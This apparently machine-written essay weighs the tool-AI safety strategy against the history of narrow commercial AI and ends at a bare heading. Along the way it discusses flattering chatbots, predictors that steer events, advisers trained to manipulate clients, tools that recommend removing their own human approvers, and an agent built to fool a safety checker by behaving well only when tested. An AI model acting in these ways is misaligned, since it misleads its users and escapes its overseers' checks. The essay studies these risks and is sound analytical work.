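# What the commercial record of narrow, custom-built AI says about tool-AI safety strategies

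## Narrow systems, tools and agents: the terms and what business history can test

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that informs or assists people who still decide what to do. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, want society to build tools of this kind instead of autonomous systems that can take on almost any job. The main objection is that tools will earn less, so firms and states that forgo autonomous systems will lose to those that build them. Nobody can test this directly in advance, but companies have bought and sold limited, purpose-built AI since around 1980, and software for mathematical planning for a few decades longer. Their experience bears on whether such systems are profitable, how long they last and what buyers want next.

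### Breadth, autonomy and checkability

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents by what a program does with the result of its calculation. His text, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. Both tools and agents calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the available data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out A. This definition does not limit how many subjects the program can deal with, and Karnofsky argued that even an AI with general intelligence could run as a tool.

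Later usage is less tidy. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people across the board, Aguirre (2025) says the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of the three could then still be a tool. Yet the essay's glossary describes Tool AI as a mix of general-purpose AI, narrow AI and guaranteed control, which puts several properties under one label. Similarly, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, makes generality one of four conditions for counting as an agent. That is sensible for a catalogue of high-impact products, but it excludes a great deal of narrow software that acts without asking for approval.

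The word "agent" has no settled meaning either, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of software tools. A workable common definition is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without someone approving each step.

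Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. A narrow system is software for one task or a small family of tasks and is of little use outside them, while a general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it. A narrow system can be mass-produced or custom-built. A chess program is narrow, and its maker can sell the same copy to a million people. A custom-built, or bespoke, system fits one customer's data, rules and operations, so the supplier has to redo much of the work for the next customer, which affects profit a good deal.

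Autonomy comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts systems by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An approver has more power in principle, though the paper notes that users may stop paying attention and give meaningless approvals. Autonomy also changes how a system can cause harm, since bad advice does damage only if someone follows it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

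Checkability is how far people can establish, before or during use, that a system does what it should. Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which shows that it does what is needed in real use. Both depend on requirements precise enough to test. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that must refuse to help once a passenger has flown any part of the trip, which anyone can check against the booking. An instruction to "refuse anything unsafe" can't be checked this way unless someone has defined "unsafe". Of the 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents reviewed in the paper, 85% stated no verifiable requirements, and the rest all covered agents confined to one domain.

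So narrowness makes a system easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that checking will be easy. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes MATIAS, a program that analysed farm loan applications at a Finnish bank. Its subject was very narrow, but it still needed a few thousand rules, and its builders had trouble verifying, validating and maintaining them. Aguirre makes the related point that people can predict the scope of what a narrow AI system will do, though often not the results. For example, a strong chess program will only play chess, but it will play moves that no human foresaw.

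Familiar products show how freely the properties combine.

| System | Breadth | Autonomy | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Narrow | Advises; the driver decides | Whether the stored map holds a faster route, but not whether the map is current |
| Card-fraud filter | Narrow | Acts, by blocking payments | Error rates on past payments; seldom the verdict on a single new one |
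| Self-driving taxi | Fairly narrow: driving only | Acts, with remote staff on call | Crash and intervention rates, but not every street scene in advance |
| Chatbot | General | Mostly advises | One answer at a time; nobody can list all possible requests |
| Coding agent | General | Acts, by editing files and running commands | The finished code, with tests; the steps along the way, from logs |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put numbers on some of these, scoring autonomy and generality separately from 0 to 5. They rate Waymo's self-driving car as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022 (4 versus 2), but less general (2 versus 3).

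The table classes the coding agent as general because a system that can write and run code can do most things a computer can do. For that reason, Staufer and colleagues count Anthropic's Claude Code as general-purpose but leave out coding-only products such as GitHub Copilot. A system's position in the table can also change. A chatbot that gains access to a browser and a payment system moves from advising to acting, with no change to the underlying model. Autonomy is often the easiest of the three properties to alter, because it can depend on little more than where the output goes. A supplier under pressure to automate can therefore make a narrow product autonomous without making it general, so evidence that buyers want autonomy is not evidence that they want breadth.

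### How rules, optimisation models and classifiers work

Three trades supply most of the commercial evidence: expert systems, operations research and narrow machine learning.

An expert system applies hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. It keeps a working memory of facts about the case and, in Brachman and Levesque's (2005) account, repeatedly recognises which rules have their conditions satisfied, resolves which of them to fire, and acts by changing the memory, until no rule fires. Indiana University's *Production System for Animal Identification* is a classroom example. Its memory starts with the facts that an animal kicks, chews cud and has two humps. Two rules match, and a tie-break picks the one that infers "ruminant" from "chews cud", so the program adds that fact. On the next cycle the same rule still matches but would add nothing new, so the program skips it,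 and a rule about the number of humps adds "humps". The program can then apply a third rule, that a ruminant with humps is a camel.

A reader can follow every step of that run, which helps when a loan officer or a doctor asks for the reason behind a conclusion. Adding rules causes trouble, because each new one may fire in combinations its author never thought of. Many commercial systems stayed small. In *Expert systems*, Shadbolt (1989) quotes the researcher Alan Bundy, who described a typical British one as a fault-finding program for a specialised piece of hardware, with fewer than 100 rules, running on a PC. Suppliers sold the reasoning program as an empty "shell", and the customer supplied the rules. Some larger systems also did well, including XCON, which worked out the components for computer orders.

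Operations research uses mathematical models, chiefly optimisation, to plan and schedule real operations. An optimisation model consists of decisions to fill in, an objective to make as large or as small as possible, and constraints that every acceptable plan must satisfy. Suppose a mill makes x tonnes of one animal feed at a profit of $30 a tonne and y tonnes of another at $20. The first feed takes two hours of grinding per tonne and the second takes one. The mill has 100 grinding hours and storage for 80 tonnes. The problem is then:

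maximise 30x + 20y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 100, x + y ≤ 80, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

Making only the more profitable feed uses up the grinding hours at 50 tonnes and earns $1,500. The best plan is 20 tonnes of the first feed and 60 of the second, which earns $1,800. Anyone can confirm that no plan earns more, because multiplying the grinding and storage constraints by ten and adding them together gives 30x + 20y ≤ 1,800.

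A solver is a reusable program that does this for any problem stated in the right mathematical form, including problems with many thousands of unknowns. It is therefore sold to customers in many industries, while the model of the mill is custom-built. When the decisions must be whole numbers (one cannot send half a lorry), the search can take too long, and the solver may stop early with a good plan and a bound on how much better the best one could be. The proof covers only the model, so the plan passes verification but fails validation if no farmer will buy 60 tonnes of the second feed.

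Narrow machine learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a specialist. To build a fraud filter, engineers collect past card payments that investigators have labelled fraudulent or genuine, and describe each by features such as the amount, the hour and the distance from the last purchase. A model with adjustable weights turns these features into a probability of fraud. In Aguirre's example of image recognition, training scores the model by the probability it gave to the correct label, adjusts the weights to raise that probability next time, and repeats these steps a huge number of times. Engineers then measure the error rate on cases they kept out of the training data.

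The classifier outputs only a probability of fraud, p, and someone has to decide what to do with it. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $400 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it $10 by annoying customers. Blocking then saves money on average when 400p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above 1 in 41, even though a payment at that threshold is genuine 40 times out of 41. The bank can use the same classifier whether it sends payments above the threshold to an analyst or lets the software block them at once.

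Checking here is statistical. A good error rate on last year's payments is weak evidence about any single payment, and it holds for next year only if next year's payments resemble last year's. They stop resembling them when thieves change their methods, a problem engineers call distribution shift. The reasons for a verdict can also be impossible to find. Shadbolt warned as early as 1989 that the behaviour of neural networks is virtually impossible to explain, because their knowledge is spread across a mass of connection weights.

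### What "sustainable" means, and for whom

A narrow system is commercially sustainable if it is still in use after years, is worth more than its upkeep, and can support a supplier. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so age alone is a poor measure. Two systems that Nurminen and colleagues built at Nokia lasted about equally long, but only one, DXCON, was worth more than its upkeep for most of that time. DXCON configured telephone exchanges, and staff used it for several hundred deliveries from 1990 until about 1997, when the fixed-exchange business lost importance and Nokia dropped it. The other, a cable-design program called CabCon, stayed in limited and mostly experimental use for about seven years and never satisfied its users.

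Continued use is also weaker evidence than it seems because it shows at most that the owner thinks a system's benefits exceed its upkeep. If a system cost $1 million to build, saves $300,000 a year and needs $200,000 a year in maintenance, its owner is right to keep it running for the net gain of $100,000 a year. But it takes ten years to earn back the original outlay, even ignoring interest, and a firm that foresaw this might never have built the system.

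Whether a program can support a supplier is a separate question. Nokia's plant-design program NICAD could, since a spin-off company took it over in 1989 and was still developing it more than a decade later. A program that one firm writes for itself may be very valuable without ever having a seller.

The value of a system to the firm that uses it and the profit of the firm that sells it can therefore move in opposite directions. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) describes such a split. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller, and numerous vendors failed or had to reorganise. Many companies that used the technology nevertheless remained enthusiastic and went on building important applications. Both results matter for a strategy that relies on tools, because users' gains create the demand and sellers' profits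 determine whether anyone outside government will pay to develop better tools.

### The limits of the evidence

Much of the evidence on savings comes from people with a stake in them. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* bases its account of the benefits of implementation on a survey of 74 knowledge engineers, the specialists who build expert systems. Nurminen and colleagues say they helped develop the eight applications they assess, which they describe as the most influential and widely used of those their group at Nokia built. Figures on agents deserve the same suspicion. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but caution that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

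Fame is also a poor guide to which systems were put to use. Shadbolt names six heavily publicised landmark early expert systems, four of which never got past the prototype stage. Failures that got little publicity left even less evidence. Nurminen and colleagues complain that published descriptions mostly cover prototypes or systems in their first short period of use, before the problems of long service appear. Gill's survey is valuable because he went back to systems from a 1987 catalogue and asked what had become of them, but it leaves out systems that never reached the catalogue.

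The most serious gap in the evidence is that past narrow systems had no general-purpose competitors. A bank that wanted to catch fraud in 2005 could buy narrow software, hire more clerks or accept more fraud. Choosing the software showed that the bank preferred it to those alternatives, but not how it would have compared with a general-purpose model that could read the same payments and also answer customers' complaints. The older history is therefore much better evidence on costs, such as upkeep and custom work, than on how narrow systems fare in competition with general ones. Only the last few years offer any direct evidence on that competition, which is a short time in which to judge whether a business lasts.

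Commercial evidence cannot settle some of the disagreements between the two camps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause systemic effects across many sectors. They may well be right, but sales figures cannot confirm it. No expert system or fraud filter was ever capable of the catastrophes that worry advocates of tool AI, so decades without such a catastrophe prove nothing about stronger systems. Prices don't settle the question either, because buyers pay for what a system does for them, and a small chance of disaster for everyone else barely affects the price. The accounts of banks and telephone companies also cannot show what a government would do if it believed that a rival state was about to gain a military advantage from autonomous AI.

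## The case for building tools instead of autonomous general systems

Advocates of tool AI agree that people should keep making the important decisions, but they disagree about what to give up to ensure this. Some would only stop software from acting on its own answers, and would let its makers build it as general as they like. Others would limit each system's task, or prohibit only certain combinations of properties. A company allowed to sell only advice has a different business from one allowed to sell only narrow products, so the commercial record has different implications for each proposal.

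### Keeping the answer and dropping the action

Karnofsky made his case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explains why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute wanted to work out how to build a very powerful agent whose goals were good for people. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that nobody can run a trial of an agent that will be too powerful to stop.

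A tool lets people evaluate an action before anyone takes it, because it reports its best-scoring option along with the likely intermediate effects and the runners-up. IBM's Watson worked as an agent when it answered questions on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its leading answers and their scores. Nothing in such a program rewards misleading the reader. Karnofsky expected mistakes, such as ranking the wrong option first after misinterpreting a question, but saw no reason to expect deception. He also thought a very capable tool could help researchers solve the safety problems of agents before anyone built an agent.

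Karnofsky considered the objection that a program may need more data before it can score its options, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool can take its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. People can later stop reviewing particular steps in a given field once experience shows that those steps work. If programmers use a tool to improve its own code, they can stop after a set number of rounds and keep the result as another tool. He had a weaker answer to the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. He replied that such a programmer would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be right, but it means that tools need protection from competitors who refuse the same restriction.

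The proposal also assumes that programmers can separate calculation from execution. Karnofsky thought this was possible for practically all the software of 2012. It is less obviously possible for a chatbot, which has no distinct list of scored options. Developers train it to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that evaluators approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that both stages of training can produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified, which they call implicit agency. A chatbot that flatters its user is a mild example. It only displays text, but training has shaped that text by its effect on the reader. Removing such a system's ability to act would not make it the kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind.

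### Bounding the task or the combination

Karnofsky restricted only autonomy, while Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, limited the task instead. In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, general capability belongs to a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. One of his main examples is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superb translation system may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it applies that knowledge only to the translation. A system can therefore have very broad knowledge and still do a narrow job, so limiting its task need not reduce quality much.

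The collection of services becomes general because one of them develops new services. A customer describes a need, and separate systems interpret the request, suggest designs, ask for clarification, build and test the product, and monitor it in use. The finished product doesn't rewrite itself after release, so engineers can test a stable version at length beforehand. They may not understand how a component works, but they can restrict the information and computing power it receives and use independently developed systems to criticise its output.

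Drexler also described how developers could avoid training an adviser to manipulate its clients. Suppose one plan is worth $100 to a client who follows it, but only 20% of clients would. Another plan is worth $60, and 50% would follow it. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If developers score the program on actual results, the $100 plan averages $20 and the $60 plan averages $30, and the program can raise either average by learning to persuade or flatter clients. If they score each plan only on what it would achieve once accepted, the $100 plan scores higher and persuasion doesn't raise the score. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

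Agents fit this model if their jobs are bounded. Drexler saw no need for a single autonomous agent that can do everything and modify itself. He called the incentives to build one "remarkably small", because the services would already supply whatever it could offer. This is an economic forecast as much as a safety proposal, and he did not rely on it entirely. He thought somebody would probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want it. He also wrote that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

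Language models have since weakened part of the forecast. Drexler expected developers to get breadth by combining specialised systems, but a single trained model can now translate, summarise and write programs, so a developer can get much of that breadth without combining systems. Customers may still want a bounded product, and a supplier can make one by restricting a general model to a single job.

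Aguirre would rule out only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples of the least problematic systems: an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous; a small language model, which is general; and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players and is extremely capable at that one game. Companies could still sell products that combine two of the properties, though these would need major efforts to manage. The proposal would therefore leave many of today's commercial products alone.

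Aguirre makes checkability a condition for permitted systems that act on their own. He wants a guarantee that limits what such a system can do, given as a probability with a reason to believe it. Makers of safety-critical equipment already supply such figures, for example the mean time between failures. If a part fails on average once in 100,000 hours and an operator runs 50 of them for 2,000 hours a year, the operator should expect about one failure a year and can plan for it. For software, Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof, the aim of a research programme known as guaranteed safe AI. He notes that engineers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, but calls extending this to AI itself very ambitious.

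Aguirre acknowledges that the permitted systems could help somebody design a chemical weapon, impersonate people, displace workers or manipulate customers, and that restricting autonomy does little about a person who gives a harmful instruction. On whether society can manage such powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". He concludes more hopefully that decent institutions could probably do it, but this applies only while tools stay comparable to the leading systems of 2025. Developers have since gone well past that level, so his conclusion covers less of the current market than it did when he wrote it.

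In 2025, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers published *AI Pathways*, a Foresight Institute scenario for 2035. Its Tool AI pathway limits both the breadth and the autonomy of AI systems without eliminating either. The systems are controllable and often narrow, and they speed up progress without replacing human judgement. Society does not pursue "too much general or agentic intelligence", but it is still heavily automated. Public funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens.

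Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a future of this kind, at least for the near term. One of the two later remarked that people mostly saw it as an interim solution, leaving society free to develop AGI once it was better prepared. A proposal to make it permanent might have met a different response. The preferences of experts chosen for interview are weak evidence of what customers will buy, but if the arrangement is temporary, tools would need to attract investment only for some years or decades. Investors would also know that the limits on the tools' strongest competitors might be temporary.

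### A predictor that does not act

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. The proposal is more technical than the others and does not call for narrow AI. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. The plan would limit the first two while pursuing intelligence, including understanding of any depth and scope.

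The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a model that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model instead calculates the probability of the next piece of text, so it can give a high probability to a falsehood that people often repeat.

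Training begins with a sorting of the data. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results count as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that a certain source made a certain statement, with the date and context. Whether the statement is true remains an unknown for the Predictor to estimate. Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. Assume that 20% of similar drugs work, and that companies announce success for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. Bayes' rule gives:

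P(works | announcement) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

The announcement raises the probability only from 20% to 27%. A model trained to imitate press releases would mostly learn to repeat the claim that the drug works.

For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as a possible cause or the outline of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over them to reach its answer. People can inspect these statements as well as the final probability.

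Engineers train the Predictor to match the probabilities that follow from this fixed data and a set of starting assumptions. They never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this restriction consequence-invariance. A model rewarded for its accuracy after release could earn more reward by steering events to match its predictions. LawZero illustrates this danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the match. Engineers may add later observations to a future version's data, but only as ordinary records.

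Ordinary program code around the Predictor controls whether to release an answer. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The code then queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the user saw that figure, gets 30%, and withholds the answer. More exactly, the code compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If the probability of harm without the answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm from about 0.01 to 0.43, a 42-fold rise, or ln 42 ≈ 3.7 in log-odds. The designers set the largest acceptable rise in advance.

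The same procedure can check an agent. If the agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of harm before other code allowed or blocked the installation. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives research as the other main use, where the system would generate hypotheses in fields such as medicine, climate change and cybersecurity.

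LawZero's formal safety case, released in July 2026, deals with the risk that training accidentally produces a Predictor with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reason that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that patterns of this sort are extremely rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training searches for them. In simplified notation, their main theorem is:

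P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit to the training objective, with each predictor weighted by its chance of arising before any training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to think both quantities are small and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. It also sets requirements for how the data must be sorted, but doesn't provide a finished method. The theorem therefore has the form of the guarantee Aguirre asks for, but nobody can yet calculate the bound for a working system.

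The safety case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious inputs or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures danger by what the data imply, so it could miss a hazard that the data barely reveal. The gap on agents matters most for a business, because customers may well want agents. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on Bengio's programme, points out that surrounding code can easily give the Predictor goals, so keeping it free of them is a matter of governance. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable but also treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

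Nobody has yet shown that customers would pay for such a system. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate its work from market and government pressure, and it runs on grants and donations. It had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million more (LawZero, 2026). That money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The system is still in development, and in July NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero will use to train and evaluate its core components.

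Public money on this scale shows that two governments want the research done, but it isn't evidence of a market. If a market appears for the Predictor as a guardrail, the buyers will be organisations that run agents, so sales would rise as agents spread. A company could profit from selling it without slowing the adoption of autonomous systems.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also place most of the intelligence in a predictor, but they accept that people will build agents and that some will run without a human in the loop. They expect tools and agents to specialise more than compete, because other methods struggle to match training on a fixed body of data at turning computing power into intelligence. Replying to the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that agents will win, Barak cited GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. He said that its text predictor, which he compared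 to a forklift, took 99.9% of the computing to build, and that a light adapter on top turned it into a useful chatbot.

Developers have since put much more computing into training models to carry out tasks, so the 99.9% is out of date. A weaker form of the argument still holds as long as most of an agent's knowledge comes from prediction. Sellers of tools and sellers of agents would then have most of their development costs in common, and a small tool company could adapt a predictor that somebody else had paid for. But anyone who had the predictor could also easily undo the restriction to tools by adding the comparatively small part that acts.

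### Economic claims that business history can test

Society gives up much less by building tools instead of autonomous general systems if tools can deliver most of what people want from AI. Aguirre claims that they can deliver almost everything. He points out that systems for speech, images and scientific prediction are already superhuman at their own tasks, and argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist when human physicists could use better tools. He accepts that some medical advances would come later, and considers this a real drawback. But he argues that society can still build AGI once it knows how to do so safely, and may not recover if it builds it too soon.

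The benefit of software without autonomy depends heavily on the cost of human approval. If software saves $10 a case before review and each review costs $1, the owner keeps 90% of the saving. If review costs $9, the owner keeps only 10% and has a strong reason to stop reviewing. The case for tools is therefore a set of smaller claims about particular trades. The useful evidence for each trade is how much users gained from advice alone and whether they dropped human review once they trusted the software.

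Aguirre also predicts that tool AI would be an enormous industry, with as much room for start-ups as now and probably more. Companies that could no longer build ever larger models would invest in making smaller ones better and more specialised. This forecast assumes a ban on AGI and caps on computing power. Under such a ban, tool sellers would have no autonomous general competitors, just as sellers of expert systems and planning software had none, so the older business history is relevant. If those earlier suppliers struggled because of upkeep or custom work, a ban would not remove those costs. The comparison is imperfect because Aguirre would still permit general models that only advise, and these could take customers from narrow products.

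Drexler predicted that companies would see little reason to build general agents even when they were free to. This prediction is harder to test. The older sales records cannot confirm it, so the relevant evidence comes from recent customers who could choose between a bounded service and a general system for the same job.

Advocates also claim that people can check limited systems well enough to rely on them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on checking agents: any program that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe will be wrong about at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the checker on its own code, then makes a dangerous request if labeled safe and a harmless one if labeled unsafe.

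The theorem applies to a checker that must take any agent as input and always give a verdict. Engineers can avoid both conditions by building only systems of a kind they know how to check, and rejecting any that the checker can't decide. The paper objects that deciding which machines a checker will work for is essentially the same problem. This is a serious difficulty for someone who has to judge strangers' programs, but less serious for a builder who starts from a checkable design, such as the feed mill's planning model. Such a builder will still reject some systems that are both safe and useful. Whether customers will accept this depends on how much they wanted the rejected systems, and on whether the checks catch the failures that lose them money.

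## The case that agents will outcompete tools

Critics of tool AI doubt that customers will accept its limits for long, because a rival can always offer a system without them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this case with two arguments. The economic argument is that having a person approve each step slows down the whole process. The argument about intelligence is that a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments will learn better than one that can only answer questions. Gwern concludes that a world of tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium", since users of agents will outcompete users of tools on both counts.

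### The human bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the share of the time that a person takes at the outset, and let s be the factor by which a machine speeds up everything else. Then:

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a clerk needs an hour to settle an insurance claim, and half of that hour goes on a final check that only a person may do, so h = 0.5. Software that does the rest ten times faster cuts the hour to 33 minutes, a speedup of 1.8. Software that is a hundred times faster cuts it to just over 30 minutes, and no software can bring the speedup above 2. If the check takes only six minutes, h is 0.1 and the maximum speedup is 10.

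The temptation to drop the human check grows as the software improves. If the software also did the check, at the same speed as everything else, it would settle the whole claim s times faster than the clerk did. Dividing s by the speedup with the check in place shows that removing the person would speed up the work by a further factor of 1 + h(s − 1), which rises with s.

| Machine speedup, s | Overall speedup, h = 0.5 | Extra gain from removing the person | Overall speedup, h = 0.1 | Extra gain from removing the person |
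|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 times | 5.3 | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 times | 9.2 | 10.9 times |

Customers who were content with advice from slow software may therefore not stay content as it gets faster.

Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, where firms compete to act on prices within tiny fractions of a second, too fast to wait for a person to decide. In chess, the shift from human to machine decisions was gradual. In tournaments that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that their programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, even misclicks.

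Trading programs and chess engines are narrow, so these examples show pressure toward autonomy but not toward breadth. The separate argument for breadth appears in Gwern's essay only in a footnote quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a modern economy has too many kinds of task for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready.

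The bottleneck also matters more in some industries than in others. Amdahl's law describes the wait for a single case, so it limits what an insurer can save on each claim. It doesn't limit how many claims the insurer can settle, because the insurer can hire more reviewers to work in parallel. The value of speed also varies. A trader who acts a second late may lose the trade, while a farmer can usually wait a day for a loan decision.

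Firms can also review only some cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each AI system gave a confidence level with its verdict, and the least confident verdicts were assigned to a clinician for review. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability the first needed review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. No clinician took part, so these figures assume that reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

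If review takes half the time a case used to take, as in the first insurance example, reviewing only 29.6% of cases raises the maximum average speedup from 2 times to about 6.8 times. But the software's verdict then takes effect without human review in the other 70% of cases. Karnofsky allowed people to stop reviewing steps that experience had shown to work, so a firm could follow his advice and still move from a tool to an agent, one kind of case at a time.

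Buying an agent doesn't fully remove the bottleneck, because somebody still has to specify the job and catch errors as they build up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to the share of decisions that need human judgement. If each step of a job succeeds independently with probability 0.99, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of success between checks above 80%, a person has to check at least every 22 steps. At 0.999 per step, the interval grows to 223 steps. Work that a machine can check, such as code with a set of tests, needs much less human checking.

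*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of how firms divide jobs between people and AI, supports a similar conclusion. Each hand-off to a person has a cost, but removing the hand-off is worthwhile only once AI is reliable enough to carry out a longer chain of steps. The economic argument for agents is therefore strong only when the software is reliable.

Human review may also be worth less than it costs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises developers for measuring success mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and for treating oversight as a separate matter. If reviewers catch few defects, a firm loses little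 by dismissing them. That would strengthen the commercial case for agents and weaken the safety case for tools.

### Learning by acting

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are far more informative than others. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within a tenth of a degree, at what temperature between 0 and 100 degrees a glue fails. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand tests, but an engineer who chooses each temperature after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and finish in ten. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result for machine learning. On a simple problem, a program that can choose its examples may need a number proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error.

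Programs can make many other useful choices, such as which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question, or which neural network design to train. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that never appeared in the human games.

Most of this freedom doesn't require software to act unsupervised in the world. A developer can let a program choose its training examples, or play millions of games against itself, and then sell a finished product that only gives advice. Drexler's proposal works much like this.

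The intelligence argument is stronger where a system can learn only by trying things on real customers or in a real laboratory. Even there, a tool can recommend the most informative experiment and leave a person to run it, as Karnofsky suggested. The tool would learn as much from each experiment as an agent would, but fewer experiments would be done each week, so to that extent the intelligence argument reduces to the bottleneck argument.

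YouTube is a harder case for advocates of tools. The company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained on the later effects of its recommendations, and the lead researcher called the result YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. A system can learn those effects only by making recommendations and observing what viewers do next. The researcher also said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". Bengio's restriction on learning from consequences would rule out such a system, and he would presumably accept the commercial loss.

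*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. An owner who asks a capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal may get the answer "turn me into an agent", because the tool is itself the most effective resource the owner has. The tool needs no hidden motive to give this answer. For example, honest advice on cutting costs may well include a recommendation to stop paying people to approve the tool's advice. In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that a tool instructed to do a finite job and stop would not do this. The reply was that the tool could suggest such a plan and then stop.

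### The claim that an agent can always imitate a tool

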